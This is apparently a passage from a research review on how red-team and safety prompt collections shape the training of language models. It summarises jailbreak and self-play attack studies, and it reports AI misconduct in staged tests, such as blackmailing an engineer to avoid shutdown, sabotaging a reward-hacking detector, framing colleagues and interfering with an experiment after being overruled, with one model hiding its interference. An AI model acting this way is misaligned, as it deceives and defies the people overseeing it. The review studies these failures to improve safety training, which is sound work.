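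The experiment used refusals written by another model, with no critiques or rewrites, so it shows the effect of the prompts without the errors a model makes when it corrects itself. Kwon and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal directly. They checked only MMLU, a general knowledge test, where accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 60.4%. The copies therefore didn't refuse everything, but they might have refused harmless questions that looked like attacks.

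The attackers were trained against the original model, and the near-zero success of reinforcement learning suggests that they were not adapted to the copies. A new search against the Stable-GFlowNet copy might therefore succeed far more than 0.75% of the time, as happened when Samvelyan and colleagues repeated their search on a retrained model.

### Plain requests, disguised requests and harmless look-alikes

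*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) varied the type of prompt and measured over-refusal. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with answers. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests and plain harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about where to download copyright-free ebooks. Language models then disguised both kinds of request with two to seven tactics drawn from real users' jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for the harmful requests and helpful answers for the harmless ones.

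The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which had no prior safety training, on 300,000 general examples without refusals. For the full mixture, they added 50,000 prompts of each of the four types, and in other runs they left some types out. They tested each model on plain harmful requests, new disguised requests and a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks.

| Safety prompts used in training | Success of plain harmful requests | Success of disguised harmful requests | Success of jailbreaks from another source | Disguised harmless requests refused |
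|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain prompts corrected 97% of failures on plain prompts but only 19% of those on disguised ones. Training on disguised prompts corrected 96% of failures on disguised prompts and 65% of those on plain ones. In the formula for residual failure, g is therefore about 0.19 from plain to disguised prompts and 0.65 from disguised to plain.

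The disguised prompts were rewrites of the plain ones, so the two kinds covered much the same topics and differed mainly in tactic. A model that learns to find the harmful request in a disguised prompt may get some practice that also helps with plain requests, while plain prompts give it no practice at finding hidden ones. This would explain the asymmetry, but the experiment didn't test the explanation.

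Without the harmless look-alikes, a model trained on disguised harmful requests refused 54.8% of disguised harmless requests, presumably because it had learned to refuse the disguise. Adding disguised harmless requests to the training data cut this to 2.8%. Jailbreaks from another source also succeeded less often, 16.0% of the time instead of 44.3%, even though none of the added prompts called for a refusal. When harmful and harmless requests share a disguise, the model has to decide what to refuse based on the request itself, which should help with unfamiliar disguises too.

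Runs with fewer types probably also had fewer examples, which may explain some of these differences. Still, the results suggest that a critique-and-revise collection needs harmless prompts that look like attacks. Bai and colleagues included helpfulness prompts from crowdworkers in 2022, but the crowdworkers hadn't written them to resemble attacks.

### A fixed set of attacks or an evolving attacker

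WildJailbreak's prompts stay fixed during training, while Self-RedTeam, a smaller relative of GPT-Red, generates new attacks as the model changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One model takes turns as attacker and defender. The attacker disguises a plain harmful or harmless request from WildJailbreak, the defender answers, and a judge model scores the result. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer or a needless refusal. Reinforcement learning then updates the model in both roles.

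Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for training both the attacker and the defender. Suppose a safe, useful answer scores above zero, a refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score must be at least zero at an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If any prompt still drew a negative score, the attacker could push the average below zero by switching to that prompt, so no such prompt can exist at an equilibrium.

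The proof assumes that the attacker can choose any prompt and that the judge's scores are correct. In practice, the attacker rewrites requests from a fixed list, the judge makes mistakes, and training stops before reaching an equilibrium. The developers also add rewards that the proof doesn't include, such as one for keeping a harmful request harmful.

They compared this self-play to reinforcement learning against a fixed set of attacks, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Some runs also included ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's answers to preserve conversational quality, which otherwise fell sharply.

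| Training | Success of disguised harmful requests | Success of jailbreaks from another source | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% |
| Evolving attacker | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Evolving attacker, with ordinary fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

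Without the ordinary fine-tuning, training against the evolving attacker protected the model much better against both sets of attacks. With it, the lead on disguised requests shrank from about 24 percentage points to 13, and the lead on jailbreaks from another source disappeared. Self-play also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because self-play produced about 50% more training samples.

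The difference between the attackers was clearer. Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of the attacks, but they were only as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics.

The attacker facing the fixed defender also tended to write about disinformation campaigns regardless of the request it received, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept the original request's harmful or harmless intent. A developer can therefore give an attacker a broad list of topics and still get a narrow set of prompts.

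Self-play in this system uses single exchanges. The developers also tested the finished models with X-Teaming, in which several models plan an attack over a conversation and adjust it to the target's replies. Its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell only from 76% to 66%. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single message, halved, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The training thus generalized much better to another single-message attack than to longer conversations.

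### Retraining on attacks that succeed

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) achieved a much larger improvement on X-Teaming. In each round, three automated methods attack the current model, starting from requests in WildJailbreak's training data. The system keeps the attacks that draw fully harmful answers and tries several training methods on them in short pilot runs. It then trains more fully with the most promising combinations.

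An updated model replaces the old one only if it resists attacks better and loses no more than three percentage points on either of two checks, one for following instructions and one for answering harmless requests. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no updated model qualifies. X-Teaming was not among the three methods that supplied attacks for training.

| Model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | X-Teaming, before | X-Teaming, after |
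|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05% | 0.45% | 80.50% | 16.98% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.15% | 2.60% | 100.00% | 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.15% | 0.70% | 98.74% | 37.74% |
| Safin-1 | 2.10% | 0.35% | 64.78% | 43.40% |
| Mean | 33.36% | 1.03% | 86.01% | 31.45% |

On average, training corrected 97% of the failures on new WildJailbreak requests and 63% of those on X-Teaming, so much of the correction carried over to attacks not used in training. After training, all four models failed less often on X-Teaming than the frontier models in the same test, which included GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5 and failed 56.69% to 84.85% of the time.

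The two tests count failures differently. For WildJailbreak, the judge scores one answer to each of 2,000 requests. X-Teaming tries up to ten plans for each of 159 harmful goals, with up to seven turns per plan, and counts a single fully harmful answer as a success. If each plan had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 40% of the time. Part of the gap between 1.03% on WildJailbreak and 31.45% on X-Teaming therefore comes from X-Teaming's repeated attempts.

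Good results on familiar attacks also did not reliably predict resistance to unfamiliar ones. Zheng and colleagues compared ReSI with A3, an automated method that trains on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. When DeepSeek was tested on WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 1.70% of the time after A3 and 0.70% after ReSI, so these results alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer either model. On X-Teaming, the rates were 57.23% and 37.74%.

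ReSI can't isolate the effect of the prompts, because it also chose a different combination of training method, data mix and amount of training for each model. GPT-4o judged both the training attacks and the final tests, so the models may partly have learned what GPT-4o counts as harmful.

Zheng and colleagues report a second test of unfamiliar attacks, H-CoT, which targets a model's private reasoning. Its success rates fell from 72–100% to 0–18%. However, the researchers had used some of the same H-CoT requests to choose between versions of the models, so this isn't a true held-out test.

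The models mostly remained willing to answer harmless requests. After training, Qwen and DeepSeek answered slightly more of them, while the share answered fell by 2.8 percentage points for both Ministral and Safin. Some of these requests had also been used to choose the final models.

### Training on critiques alone

Qwen and Ministral both went through a stage of training on critiques, using a method called SInternal. The target model first answers a request. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this case, then writes a critique of the answer and ends with a verdict of safe or unsafe. ReSI keeps the critique only if its verdict matches an existing label. Fine-tuning then teaches the target model to produce the critique and verdict itself, by minimising

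−log p(c, v | x, y, G)

Here x is the request, y is the target model's own answer, G is the set of safety rules, c is the critique, v is the verdict, and p is the probability the target model assigns to that critique and verdict. The loss grows as this probability falls, so training moves the target model towards the stronger model's judgement.

SInternal trains the model on critiques, whereas critique-and-revise training discards the critique and trains the model on the rewrite. SInternal's stronger critic is less likely to miss mistakes, but it can't make up for gaps in the prompts. The model also doesn't practise giving better answers at this stage, so its answers will improve only if what it learns about judging answers carries over to writing them.

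The pilot runs include a small, direct test of how the source of the prompts affects this kind of training. Zheng and colleagues trained three copies of the same partly trained version of Qwen on critiques for the same number of updates, varying only the source of the attacks.

| Source of the attacks | Successes in 128 WildJailbreak requests | Successes in 50 H-CoT requests |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 0 | 15 |
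| JailbreakSkill | 0 | 8 |
| MAGIC | 1 | 15 |

The three copies scored almost the same on the WildJailbreak test. On H-CoT, the best result came from the copy trained with prompts from JailbreakSkill, a method that builds and refines a library of attack skills. The difference of seven requests in 50 could easily be chance, but if it is real, the source of the prompts affected how well critique training carried over to unfamiliar attacks without changing the result on familiar ones.

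The researchers then expanded the JailbreakSkill training set from 1,022 examples to 4,092. Successful H-CoT attacks rose from 8 to 13, and successful WildJailbreak attacks rose from 0 to 3. The mix of examples and the length of training also changed, so the extra prompts may not have caused the increase. Still, four times as much data from the same source didn't guarantee a safer model. Reinforcement learning from that point reduced successful H-CoT attacks to 2 and successful WildJailbreak attacks to 0, so the final Qwen results reflect both critique training and reinforcement learning.

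### Changing the prompts in a critique-and-revise loop

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *IterAlign*, had models rewrite their own answers and ran the process separately on three prompt collections. The model answers a batch of prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo picks out the bad answers, and GPT-4 proposes principles that would have prevented them. The model then checks each bad answer against the new principles, rewrites it, and trains on the rewrites before the next batch.

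One collection contains 38,961 attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022. Another, HarmfulQA, has 1,960 harmful questions on ten topics. The smallest, DangerousQA, has 200 questions that an OpenAI model generated when prompted with six adjectives, including "toxic" and "illegal".

Chen and colleagues tested whether the models could pick the less harmful of two prepared answers. The table shows the percentage correct.

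| Model | Before training | After crowdworker attacks (38,961) | After HarmfulQA (1,960) | After DangerousQA (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 77.6% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 79.3% | 93.1% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 89.7% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.2% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 67.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 79.3% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 91.4% | 91.4% | 89.7% | 91.4% |

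Training on the crowdworker attacks improved the scores of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B by 15.5 and 13.8 percentage points, while the other collections improved them by no more than 5.2. Llama 2 13B gained most from HarmfulQA. The two Chat models, which Meta had already trained for safety, barely changed with any collection.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the crowdworker attacks worked well on the 7B models because they resembled the test questions and because the collection was large enough to include unusual cases. Size can't be the whole explanation, since DangerousQA did as well as HarmfulQA on Vicuna 7B and slightly better on Llama 2 7B with about a tenth as many prompts.

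When Vicuna 7B responded to the crowdworker attacks, GPT-3.5 Turbo found bad answers in only 81 batches. Most of the corrections came early, and later prompts largely repeated problems Vicuna had already learned to handle.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of seed prompts. Changing the collection also changed the principles, because GPT-4 derived them from the failures. One late principle for Vicuna 7B was about checking arithmetic, which has little to do with harm. The researchers trained each model only once per collection. The scores are consistent with a test of 58 questions, in which each question is worth 1.7 percentage points, and many of the differences amount to only one or two questions. The models also chose between prepared answers, which doesn't show what they would write when attacked.

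The paper reports that Llama 2 7B scored 81.4% overall on harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty and other questions after training on HarmfulQA. This is probably a misprint, because the separate scores imply about 69.2%. With that correction, training on the crowdworker attacks gave the best overall result for all four models that lacked Meta's safety training.

Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI doesn't add to this comparison, because it drew the prompts for both training stages from the same Anthropic data.

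IterAlign compares human-written prompts with generated ones, but the crowdworkers' collection is 195 times the size of DangerousQA. In another comparison that might seem relevant, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained on older public safety data, including the crowdworker attacks, answered 66.0% of plain harmful requests, while a model trained on WildJailbreak's generated prompts answered 3.1%.

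However, the older data came with much weaker answers. Its makers had collected pairs of answers and marked which was better, but the better one could still be poor. The model trained on this data did worse on plain requests than the one trained with no safety data, so the answers were probably a large part of the problem.

None of these studies compares equal numbers of human-written and generated prompts. A fair comparison within critique-and-revise training would also need to use the same topics, principles and critic for both, and to test with attacks from neither source.

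## Experiments on chat prompts and misconduct by agents

Most experiments that compare prompt collections test how a model responds to a user who wants something harmful, but agents can also do damage that nobody asked for. Developers whose seed prompts are nearly all chats rely on good conduct in chat to carry over to those cases. In two Anthropic studies, good conduct learned from ordinary chat prompts carried over poorly, but training on one unusual set of chat prompts worked as well as training on staged agent tasks.

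### Safety training after reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model learning to program might make its program exit with a success signal before the tests run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat this way. They told a pretrained model about such tricks, either in its prompt or through extra training on invented documents that described them. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the tricks worked.

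The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It hid its aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. When the researchers had it help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to others.

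MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, which used reinforcement learning on chat-like prompts and no critique or revision. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. In the residual-failure formula, g was high for chat and low for agent tasks.

Safety training on more varied prompts also worked for agent tasks. However, the added prompts resembled the tests, so the improvement may have come from practice on similar situations rather than from variety. Testing this would require added prompts that are just as varied but unlike the tests. Still, the same training method corrected misconduct by agents once the prompts included situations like those in the tests, so the narrow prompts were probably the main reason it had failed before.

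Two other remedies did not change the safety prompts. One was to prevent the cheating. The other was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheats, but the cheating is less likely to lead to other misconduct, presumably because the model no longer associates cheating with being a bad AI.

Safety training can also leave problems that standard tests don't detect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on examples of bad behaviour and then tried to repair them with helpful, honest and harmless examples. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved again in contexts that resembled the bad training data. Inoculation had a similar weakness, since the inoculation prompt could bring the misconduct back.

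### A partial replication

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiment exactly, because the model and the coding tasks are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an attempt to reproduce it on four open models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In one version, the prompt described three tricks and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the tricks. Both versions ended with reinforcement learning on programming problems where the tricks worked.

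All four models learned to cheat under most training settings when the prompt described the tricks. Both Olmo models also learned to cheat from documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Other misconduct was much less consistent. The table gives the misconduct rates for the Olmo models that learned to cheat from documents.

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
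|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The averages depend heavily on a single test. In the first run, the model framed a colleague 65% of the time, but its average on the other five tests was 2.4%. The documents alone, before any cheating, also increased misconduct in two of the four models, which did not happen at Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter grader because the original graders had counted gibberish and confusion as misconduct. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

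The replication supports the claim that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct, but only in some models and mostly in one or two tests. It did not test chat-based safety training, so the finding about prompts still rests on Anthropic's experiment.

The Olmo results are a reason for some caution about that finding. These models had no chat-based safety training after the cheating, yet they answered direct questions fairly well and often framed a colleague in a staged scenario. A gap between chat tests and scenarios can therefore exist without such training. The stronger evidence in Anthropic's experiment is that the safety training fixed the chat results but left misconduct in agent tasks.

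### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

The second Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why*, began with a fault in released models. In a staged scenario from 2025, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, and models from other developers behaved similarly. Nobody in the scenario asks for blackmail, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests does not cover this case.

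Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, some other part of the training might have generalised badly, or the lack of tool use in the safety data might have been responsible. They now think the third explanation is largely right. Chat data had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with.

They hypothesize that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where safety training covers too little. When a prompt describes the model's own shutdown and an engineer's affair, the model may treat it as the opening of a dramatic story and predict what an AI would do next. Pretraining text contains plenty of science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

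Several results fit this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training on a smaller model, concentrating on the safety data. Misconduct fell slightly, then levelled off early. Misconduct should have risen if the training had been rewarding blackmail, and should have kept falling if the data had covered the problem.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when it was given a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still high for Claude. Safety training seems to have improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how an AI behaves.

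Finally, they tried to change that general idea. They had a pretrained model write stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, with none of the stories aimed at blackmail or the other test scenarios. Then they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of a word), followed by generic chat transcripts. Misconduct was significantly lower than in a model trained only on the transcripts.

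This is good evidence that pretraining contributes to the misconduct, but it doesn't fully establish that the lack of tool use in the safety data was the cause. Stories about well-behaved AIs might improve a model's conduct whatever caused the misconduct. The direct test would be to retrain Claude 4 with safety examples that involve tool use added and everything else unchanged.

### Training on close copies of the tests

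To reduce the misconduct, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The researchers measured Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic published the blackmail scenario after Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining, so the scenario wasn't in the pretraining data. Before the fine-tuning, Sonnet 4's rate was 22%.

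For the first training set, the model responded to the scenarios and a judge discarded the responses in which it misbehaved. That left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, all showing good conduct in situations very similar to the tests. Training on them lowered misconduct only to 15%. Selecting responses with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, probably because that model was also a poor judge of conduct in such situations.

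Kutasov and colleagues then improved the responses by adding a passage to the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) while it wrote them. The passage was about being open, respecting rules and opposing deception. They removed it before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. Training on responses written with the best version of the passage lowered misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

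The model resists the temptation in both kinds of response, but discusses it more in those written with the extra passage. In one of these, the model reasons that changing performance data would falsify records, and decides to finish its assigned work and object to the unfair measurement through proper channels. In a response written without the passage, the model mostly weighs speed against safety and rules out sabotage in a single sentence.

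The prompts in this experiment were about as close to the tests as prompts can be, but training with the plainer responses corrected only about a third of the failures, while training with the better responses corrected 86%. The difference remained when the researchers cut each set to 8,000 transcripts, so set size doesn't explain it. Prompts that cover the tests well evidently achieve little if the responses are weak.

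In one variation, the researchers made the prompts harder by placing an instruction to stop at nothing in front of very well-behaved responses and leaving it there during training. That instruction normally increases misconduct, but training with it reduced misconduct further. Training on examples of good conduct under more pressure may have helped.

### Advice to users with dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training data that looked less like the tests, because improvements would then be more likely to extend to untested situations. Their best data consisted of chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model helps them think it through. The model does not face the dilemma itself and takes no action.

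In one example, a security architect at a power grid wants to relax the rule that staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, because attacks now move faster than the approvals. Claude declines to choose a new threshold. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and proposes automating small, reversible measures while requiring human approval for anything likely to disrupt service.

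| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Close copies of the tests, ordinary good responses (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Close copies, responses with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Close copies, responses with ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
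| Advice, without editing the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the responses | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of close copies. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, in which another model plays out a wide range of scenarios with the one being tested. Training on close copies hardly improved this score.

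The advice prompts and the older safety prompts are both chats, so the chat format can't be the whole reason the older prompts failed to prevent blackmail. In both the advice prompts and the tests, breaking a rule would serve a goal. That similarity may matter more than whether the model has tools or who faces the choice.

### How the advice pipeline works

The pipeline that produced the advice is a form of critique-and-revise training. Claude reads the constitution and a description of the worrying behaviour (taking extreme action to advance its own interests), then lists relevant principles. For each principle, it proposes several types of prompt and then scenarios that would test the principle. It turns each scenario into a system prompt and a user message.

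Claude then drafts a response, reviews the whole exchange and rewrites the prompt to make it more realistic. In the first drafts of the prompts, users tend to introduce themselves by name, for example, or give far more background than a real person would. The model responds to the edited prompt, with an extra instruction to follow the relevant part of the constitution. Finally, a new instance of Claude reads the exchange alongside that part of the constitution and rewrites the response to follow the constitution more closely. The model trains on this final version.

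Unlike in Anthropic's 2022 method, the principle matches the subject, and the rewrite usually improves a decent draft instead of repairing a harmful one.

Kutasov and colleagues removed two of the steps, one at a time, to see how much each contributed. Misconduct was 19% without the final rewrite, barely below the original model's 22%. It was 2% without the prompt editing, within the margin of error of the complete pipeline's result.

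The unedited prompts presented the same dilemmas as the edited ones. Editing made them sound more natural and removed some repeated patterns, so the experiment mainly tested how polished the prompts were, and its result doesn't show that the prompts hardly matter. A test of coverage would remove whole kinds of dilemma, or replace the dilemmas with ordinary harmful requests, while keeping the final rewrite. The published experiments don't include such a test.

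The final rewrite also complicates the comparison between advice and close copies, because only the advice responses went through it. The responses to the close copies were generated with the extra passage in the system prompt and filtered. Without the rewrite, advice did much worse than close copies with the extra passage (19% against about 3%), although the close copies also had about ten times as much text. Better prompts therefore can't explain all of the 28-fold saving. A fair comparison would rewrite the responses to both kinds of prompt in the same way and use equal amounts of text.

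Even so, training on the full advice set corrected nearly all the measured misconduct, although none of its prompts showed an AI facing the temptation. This is strong evidence that critique-and-revise training can generalise beyond the situations in its red-team prompts.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

A model that gives good advice may still act badly, however. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models the same dilemma twice, once asking what a person facing it should do and once putting the model in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital employee's job depends on a bonus for keeping the average emergency wait below 30 minutes, and the true average is 38. When asked about the employee, the open model OLMo-3-7B answered that they should enter the true figure. When it played the employee, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

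OLMo acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, more often than when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure. The gap depended on training after pretraining. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 showed it, but the Allen Institute's Tulu 3, built on the same pretrained model, showed none that the test could detect. Anthropic's success with advice may therefore depend on the rest of its training, and another developer using the same prompts could get a weaker result.

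When the two affected models reasoned about what was at stake before acting, they acted more in line with their own judgement, which fits the finding that responses with ethical reasoning make better training data. But the reasoning mainly moved them towards the written rule, and OLMo moved towards the rule even when following it would harm an absent third party.

### Tools the model never uses

*Teaching Claude Why* also tests the effect of prompt format more directly, using reinforcement learning. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to ordinary chat prompts that contained harmful requests. Some of the system prompts tried to make the request seem acceptable. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them.

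Mixing these prompts with the plain ones made misconduct in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests fall faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement small but significant. The topics and requests hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from what surrounded the requests.

This supports the diagnosis that Claude 4's safety data was too narrow in format. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool descriptions from that of the new system prompts, and a system prompt containing arguments for compliance makes the task harder as well as more varied. A user was also always present, so the model never had to act alone. Still, this improvement takes little work for a developer who already has a collection of seed prompts, since nobody has to write new harmful requests.

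### Changing the model before the prompts arrive

Training on documents is another way to reach situations that safety training misses. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, mixed with stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of this material lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models had a different starting point from the Sonnet 4 models in the earlier tests, so the rates can't be compared directly with the 22%.

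The model learned the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The researchers suspect this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, while chats might teach the model to make things up when someone asks about its values.

They then checked whether the improvement would survive further training. They applied reinforcement learning on harmlessness to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the documents. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed better throughout. If a model falls back on its pretraining where prompts are missing, improving that pretraining should reduce failures there without new prompts, and these results suggest that it does.

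One limitation of the study is that most of its experiments used Anthropic's small and medium models. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning reward hacking if its other training encourages it, so the methods might not have prevented the problem that MacDiarmid and colleagues created.

### Why training near a test can hide a wider failure

A safety test tries a few situations to learn about many others. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 1,000 kinds of situation, and a developer tests three of them. Training on close copies of those three could bring the measured rate to zero, so that the test no longer detects the problem, while the rate across all 1,000 falls only to 19.94%.

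Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that trained on the close copies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 runs of the staged tests. Its score for misaligned behaviour in the broader audit was also more than 50% better than Sonnet 4's, so the improvement was not limited to the staged tests. But Kutasov and colleagues report that, in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

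These models differ in many ways, so the experimental versions of Sonnet 4, which all started from the same model, provide cleaner evidence. Training on close copies of the staged tests nearly eliminated misconduct in those tests but led to little improvement in the audit.

Training on scenarios similar to a test can also mislead by making the model better at detecting tests. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test, or something similar, in about 13% of the audit's transcripts. In 100 staged scenarios very similar to its training data, it did so more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic expects this tendency is related to its decision to extend safety training to behaviours like those in the tests.

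To see whether the model's suspicion affected its conduct, the researchers found patterns in its internal activity linked to tests, fiction or fakery, and suppressed them one at a time. The model then voiced suspicion less often. In the 100 staged scenarios, misconduct rose from zero to between 1% and 5% for many of the patterns, and to 8% or 9% at most. Suppressing random patterns produced no misconduct. Sonnet 4's rate was about 11%, so in the worst case most of the apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 disappeared.

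The effect was smaller in other tests. When the model could sabotage research, suppression raised misconduct to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, misconduct stayed at zero under suppression. Sonnet 4.5 had improved, but its perfect score in the scenarios most like its training data overstated the improvement.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic left out all prompts resembling the staged tests and instead used requests from users with dilemmas. An early version of the model voiced suspicion of tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the final version voiced it about as often. Anthropic thinks that teaching Opus 4.5 to consider the motives behind a prompt may also have taught it to consider whether the prompt is a test. Suppressing this suspicion increased misconduct only slightly, in a few settings, so Opus 4.5's good conduct seems to depend less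 on recognising a test than Sonnet 4.5's does. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used somewhat different methods.

A later outside study, *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested agents in 35 new workplace scenarios across seven industries, each with a threat to the agent's goals and an opportunity to misbehave. Unlike the earlier blackmail scenario, these put the agent under no time pressure, and it had to discover the threat and the opportunity while doing its job. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of 875 runs (about 61). Its successor Sonnet 4.6, which had the newer training, misbehaved in 0.2% (about two).

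One would expect this pattern if the close copies had fixed the failures on the original tests more thoroughly than the wider problem. But Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the training, and Sonnet 4.6 is a newer model that also improved in other ways. Sonnet 4.5 also did better than most of the other developers' models, including GPT-5.4 at 12.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 62.1%.

Even the newer models did less well in a scenario that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found by searching for failures (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). A model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The project's leader has overruled the objection. Opus 4.6 stopped or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and Opus 4.5 in 8. These three models always told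 the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Twenty runs are also too few to rank the models. The results still show a kind of misconduct that the staged tests and the advice data had not removed. More ethical reasoning may not remove it either, since a model can reason carefully and still conclude that it should intervene.

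## Experiments that train in one domain and test in others

OpenAI ran an experiment very close to training a model to behave well in health conversations and then testing whether it cheats at programming. The model cheated less than before. If seed prompts strictly limited what training can correct, it would have cheated just as often. Together with Anthropic's advice data, this result is the strongest evidence against a strict limit, but it comes from reinforcement learning rather than critique and revision.

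### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits they wanted a model to have, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They had a language model write conversations that each test one trait in one of 12 domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing.

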